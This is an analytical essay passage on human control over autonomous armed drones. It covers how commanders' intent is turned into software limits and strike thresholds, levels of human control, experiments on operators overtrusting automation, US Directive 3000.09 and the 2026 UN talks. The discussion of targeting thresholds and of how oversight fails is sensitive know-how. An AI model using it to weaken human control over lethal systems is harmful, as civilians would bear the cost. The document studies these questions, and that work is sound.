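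It is also doubtful that risk acceptance applies to machines, although both assessments conclude that it does. Software can estimate that one route carries a 10 per cent chance of detection and another 30 per cent. But accepting a risk also means taking responsibility if things go wrong, as the commander in the story does when he picks the route. The changed answer on mission orders is easier to believe, at least for simple tasks. The order "Reach this point by 03:00 without crossing the road" specifies a result but not the method, and software already plans routes from instructions like this.

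### Writing intent for software

A human crew can work from a sentence of intent because its members already know what a bridge is for and why nobody should bomb a village. Software needs the sentence broken down into things it can measure. For the river crossing, the brigade might have to supply at least these:

- **A goal with a measure.** The brigade wants no supply vehicle to reach the crossing before 06:00. If the software scores vehicles destroyed instead, it may chase easy targets elsewhere while one truck gets through.
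- **Limits.** The drones must never hit the bridge, never strike within 200 metres of the farmhouses, and stop at 06:00.
- **Risk thresholds.** A drone may strike only if the chance that the vehicle is civilian is below 2 per cent. The group may lose ten drones.
- **Instructions for silence.** If the link fails, the drones may finish an attack on a target that a person has approved but may not start another.

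The software then picks the action *a* with the highest expected progress towards the goal, E[G(a)], among those that break no limit and exceed no threshold. For civilian harm, the threshold is met if P(civilian harm | a) ≤ ε, where ε is the largest risk that the commander accepts.

Hepworth and colleagues propose using existing tools such as Onto4MAT and JSwarm to translate military phrasing into a form software can use. Onto4MAT is a formal vocabulary that lets people and machines exchange information about roles, effects, limits and justifications. JSwarm is a compact language for guiding groups of robots, and it borrows its structure from Jingulu, an Australian Aboriginal language.

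The right threshold also depends on the place. Suppose recognition software correctly flags 95 per cent of military trucks and wrongly flags 5 per cent of civilian ones. On a supply track where half the vehicles are military, about 5 per cent of the vehicles it flags will be civilian. On a main road where only one vehicle in twenty is military, the same software with the same settings will flag as many civilian vehicles as military ones. A commander who reuses the threshold from last week's mission needs somebody who knows this week's traffic, and that person is more likely to be in the drone company than on the theatre staff.

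Software handles unforeseen events badly. The driver may wave a white cloth, villagers fleeing the fighting may climb onto the truck, or a ceasefire may begin at 02:00. A crew would notice, but the software may detect only a truck of the right shape, in the right area, before 06:00. Designers can program it to request human help when a scene looks unfamiliar, which will prevent some mistakes. But software does not reliably detect unfamiliar scenes, and an enemy who learns about the rule will disguise his trucks to trigger these requests.

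Von Schell's subordinate was free to choose the method because his superior trusted him to notice such things. Allowing a drone to leave its limits means relying on judgement that nobody has shown it has, while forbidding it to leave them puts it under tighter control than the subordinate was. The brigade therefore writes far more detailed instructions for a drone than it would for a crew, even when it calls those instructions "intent".

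The threat of dismissal or prosecution also cannot deter a machine. Hepworth and colleagues answer that people are behind every deployment, so there is always a chain of responsibility, and Corn and Miller likewise look to developers and commanders. But a long chain brings back the problem of many hands, and the machine's freedom worsens that problem by removing the pilot, who used to be the one person certain to have looked at the target.

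### How early a person may decide

Meaningful human control, the standard that humans should keep real influence over each use of force, has no agreed definition. Drawing on two earlier reviews, Hepworth and colleagues list four features that most definitions share. The operator has the training and information to make a good decision. The operator also has the means and enough time to intervene. The weapon behaves predictably because people have designed and tested it well. Somebody is accountable at each stage of the weapon's life, from design to disposal.

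Daniele Amoroso and Guglielmo Tamburrini, an international lawyer and a philosopher, set out one of the more demanding versions in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* (2021). They want a person in the process for three purposes: to stop a malfunction from becoming a disaster, to be someone who can answer for the attack, and to ensure that a moral agent makes decisions about life and death. They use a scale that the computer scientist Noel Sharkey developed:

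1. A person selects the target and starts the attack.
2. Software suggests several targets and a person chooses.
3. Software selects a target and a person must approve it.
4. Software selects a target and a person has a short time to veto it.
5. Software selects and attacks without a person.

Amoroso and Tamburrini make the stronger forms of human control the default and allow weaker ones only as agreed exceptions, such as for a ship's gun that has seconds to stop a missile. Their scale distinguishes weapons that need a human's approval to attack from those that attack unless a human vetoes it. If jamming cuts the link to the operator, a drone that needs approval can't attack, but one that is only subject to veto can.

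Hepworth and colleagues object that continual oversight needs a link the enemy can jam, and that it gives up the speed for which armies buy autonomous systems. They prefer "meaningful human command", in which a commander sets the intent and limits and the machine works within them. Their objection is strong against a rule that somebody must watch every second of a flight, but weaker against a rule that somebody must choose each target, since a drone can still fly to a chosen target on its own after the link fails. The second rule does prevent the drone from attacking a truck that turns up after the link fails, so the army has to decide whether attacking that truck is worth the danger of letting software choose it.

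The phrase "meaningful human command" is older. Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, starts from the problem that some systems act too fast for people to follow, some too slowly to hold anyone's attention, and some in numbers that nobody can watch at once. She proposes an "advance control directive", modelled on the document in which patients say what treatment they want if they become unable to decide. Responsible people would decide beforehand, with expert advice and without time pressure, what a weapon may do in the situations they expect.

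They would prepare by working with the weapon in simulations, exercises and trials. The simulation would slow down a fast system so that people could examine each decision, and speed up a slow one to keep them alert. A drone company could spend an afternoon in simulation learning what the recognition software does when an ambulance pulls in behind an ammunition truck, and the directive could then require the drone to break off in that case. Devitt proposes a method and leaves the requirements for particular weapons to others.

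The medical comparison has two weaknesses. First, a patient decides about his own body, while a commander decides what happens to other people without their consent. Second, according to Devitt, people are not morally responsible for what they could not have foreseen. A directive can therefore make people responsible only for situations its writers foresaw or should have foreseen, and the worst mistakes may happen in other situations. Devitt leaves open whether autonomous systems can be predictable enough.

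Another philosopher, Nathan Wood, argues that limits set beforehand can be enough to keep a weapon under human control. Older weapons make this view plausible. A gunner can't recall a shell after firing it, and a submarine crew can't always steer a torpedo after launch, yet few people say these weapons are out of human control. Their users control them by choosing when and where to fire.

The comparison between a searching drone and a shell works best when the limits on the search are tight. A shell lands within seconds near the point its crew chose, while a searching drone may meet vehicles that nobody knew about at launch. Suppose three civilian vehicles an hour use a road and the software wrongly attacks one in 200 of those it meets. A drone that searches for twenty minutes will meet about one, so the chance of a wrong attack is about 0.5 per cent. A drone that searches for six hours will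 meet about 18, and the chance rises to almost 9 per cent. Limits set beforehand can replace much of the supervision if they keep the search short and the area small. A headquarters that lets a drone search a whole district all night leaves most of the choice of target to the drone.

### Operators who supervise several drones

All the positions that keep a person in the process assume that the person will notice mistakes. Experiments give reason to doubt this when the person has to watch several machines or works with software that is usually right.

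Cummings and Guerlain (2007), in *Developing Operator Capacity Estimates for Supervisory Control of Autonomous Vehicles*, asked 42 members of the U.S. Navy to each supervise 8, 12 or 16 simulated missiles in flight and redirect them towards urgent targets. With 16 missiles, their performance and grasp of the situation were significantly worse. The results also suggested that performance drops when an operator is busy more than about 70 per cent of the time. If each drone in the bombing raid needs three minutes of manual control, an operator within that limit could handle one arrival about every four and a quarter minutes, less than half the rate in the invented example.

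The missiles flew themselves, and nobody had to identify targets on video, a task that takes far more attention. The figure of 12 therefore does not show how many armed drones one person can supervise.

Ruff, Narayanan and Draper (2002) compared approval with veto directly. Their 12 participants controlled one, two or four simulated drones by hand, by consent (the software waited for approval) or by exception (the software went ahead unless the operator stopped it). The software's advice was always right for some participants and right 95 per cent of the time for others. Approval had clear advantages over both alternatives. The sample is too small to settle the matter, but the result counts against assuming that a veto protects as well as an approval when the link is good.

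Other experiments measured overreliance. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students monitor instruments in a simulated flight, some with a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to flag an event, students using it responded correctly 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for those without it. Students followed the aid's wrong recommendations in about 65 per cent of cases, although the other instruments showed the mistake. If drone operators behaved the same way, and software made 50 wrong proposals in every 1,000, they would let about 32 of the 50 through.

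People can become less watchful when automation is reliable. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) gave people an automatic monitor whose reliability either stayed constant or varied. People caught about a third of the monitor's failures when its reliability was constant and about four fifths when it varied. If an army improves its recognition software, operators may therefore check it less, which would cancel part of the improvement.

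*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), by Holbrook and colleagues, reports the experiment closest to a drone strike. Participants briefly saw images from a simulated drone, judged whether each showed an enemy or civilians, and then heard a robot's opinion. Although the robot disagreed at random, participants reversed their judgement in most of the cases where it disagreed, and their accuracy fell from about 70 per cent to about 50. They were not trained drone crews, and the images were hard to read, which gave them a reason to want advice, though real drone video is often blurred too.

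Operators can also trust a machine too little. Hepworth and colleagues note that an operator who won't use a system's capabilities loses their benefit and often adds to his own workload. They also warn against treating machines as comrades. In their example, a supply vehicle follows a platoon sergeant everywhere because of a software quirk, and the soldiers conclude that it likes him. A platoon that thinks this way may be slow to report the quirk as a fault.

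An army can guard against some of this. It can ask the operator for his own judgement of a vehicle before he sees the software's, so that he can compare the two. It can slip test cases with known mistakes into training and measure how many he catches. It can also set a safety limit on the number of drones per operator, which a commander may not raise simply because he is short of pilots. Each measure reduces the number of strikes per hour, and headquarters usually decides whether to accept that reduction.

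### The American directive

The main American rule on autonomy in weapon systems is Directive 3000.09. The current version dates from 25 January 2023, and Sari (2026), a legal study of how weapons select targets, still uses that version. The directive requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

The directive distinguishes weapons mainly by whether an operator chooses the target. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. The directive defines an operator as a person who operates a platform or weapon system, so, as Sari points out, the operator's judgement is always human judgement. An armed version of Ukraine's multi-drone system would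 probably count as semi-autonomous if a person chose each target and flew the final attack. A drone that searches the east road for trucks would count as autonomous, even if an officer had carefully drawn the search area.

If a drone carrying semi-autonomous weapons loses its link, as it may under jamming, the directive also bars it from selecting any target that an authorized operator has not already chosen. A brigade commander can't waive this rule in his orders, so his crews have less freedom under jamming than mission command might otherwise give them.

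Most autonomous weapons need approval from senior Pentagon officials twice, before formal development and again before fielding. The deputy secretary can waive the review for urgent military need. Some weapons are exempt, including operator-supervised systems that defend bases and crewed vehicles against sudden or massed attacks.

The directive spreads human judgement over several levels. Pentagon headquarters judges whether a type of weapon is acceptable. The field officer who authorizes its use and the operator must both take appropriate care and follow the law of war. But the directive refers to "commanders and operators" together and does not specify which of them makes each of the five choices. A colonel could set the area, the targets and the hours and leave the operator only to press a button, or he could leave all of these decisions to the operator, and either arrangement might involve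 an appropriate level of judgement. For semi-autonomous weapons, the directive does name the operator as the one who selects the target, though he may be selecting it from a list that headquarters sent him.

### The United Nations talks

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. On 4 September 2026 a group of government experts adopted a report by consensus. The group's chair presented it to a preparatory meeting, as recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* transcript. The report describes what counts as a lethal autonomous weapon, requires control and human judgement to ensure compliance with the law of war, and lists measures to reduce risk. States did not decide whether any of this would become binding.

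Like the Pentagon, the experts had difficulty deciding when a person has chosen the target. In another automatic transcript from the United Nations, the chair explains that a "specific group of targets" means a grouping that personnel have determined for themselves, such as a particular enemy formation. The three trucks by the culvert would be such a group if the crew picked them out. If the crew enters only "trucks", the software selects individual objects from a class of targets, and a weapon that works this way falls under the description of an autonomous weapon.

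The chair refers to the personnel "planning, deciding upon, or carrying out the attack". Much like the older rule on precautions, this phrase can cover a general, a staff officer or a pilot. Earlier drafts were no more specific about the level of command. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1* records that a draft discussed in January 2026 replaced "user" with "operator", which suggests the person at the controls. But a March version referred to a "chain of human command and control", according to Stop Killer Robots (2026), a campaign for a treaty. That could mean anyone from the pilot upwards.

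States also disagree about how early a person may exercise control. In 2025 the chair asked them whether judgement and control could come before the system selects and engages a target, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*. On the day the experts finished their report, Turkey answered that it did not read the text as requiring constant direct control. It understood one paragraph to allow autonomous functions, including those for self-protection and navigation, within mission parameters that a human had authorized earlier. Russia told the preparatory meeting that human control matters but that each state should decide its form. Austria supported the report but regretted that a few delegations had forced last-minute changes and that important paragraphs had been removed.

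The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposed banning autonomous weapons that target people and restricting the others to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, missiles and warships. An earlier draft had included the restriction on objects, but the July draft did not. Under this stricter rule, software could hunt for tanks near the river but not for a farmer's lorry that the enemy had loaded with ammunition, because the lorry is military only while the enemy uses it and might return to civilian use before the drone arrived. A person would have to choose that target, whatever the commander had put in his directive.

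The review conference ended on 21 November 2026 with states giving a group of experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal status, but no mandate to negotiate a binding treaty, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). The UN secretary-general had wanted a binding agreement by the end of 2026, and 163 states had supported a resolution calling for negotiations the month before the conference. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that the United States and Russia opposed binding rules, and that the conference settled on the word "develop" because some delegations objected to "negotiate".

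The conference therefore created no new duty for a drone crew or its commanders, who remain bound by the existing law of war and by national rules like the American directive. If the experts want their instrument to govern who chooses the means, it will have to do more than require human control. On Turkey's reading, a staff officer might satisfy that requirement by approving the mission parameters the previous evening, even if he had never seen the road and the operator on duty, watching the drone choose a truck, had no power to stop it.
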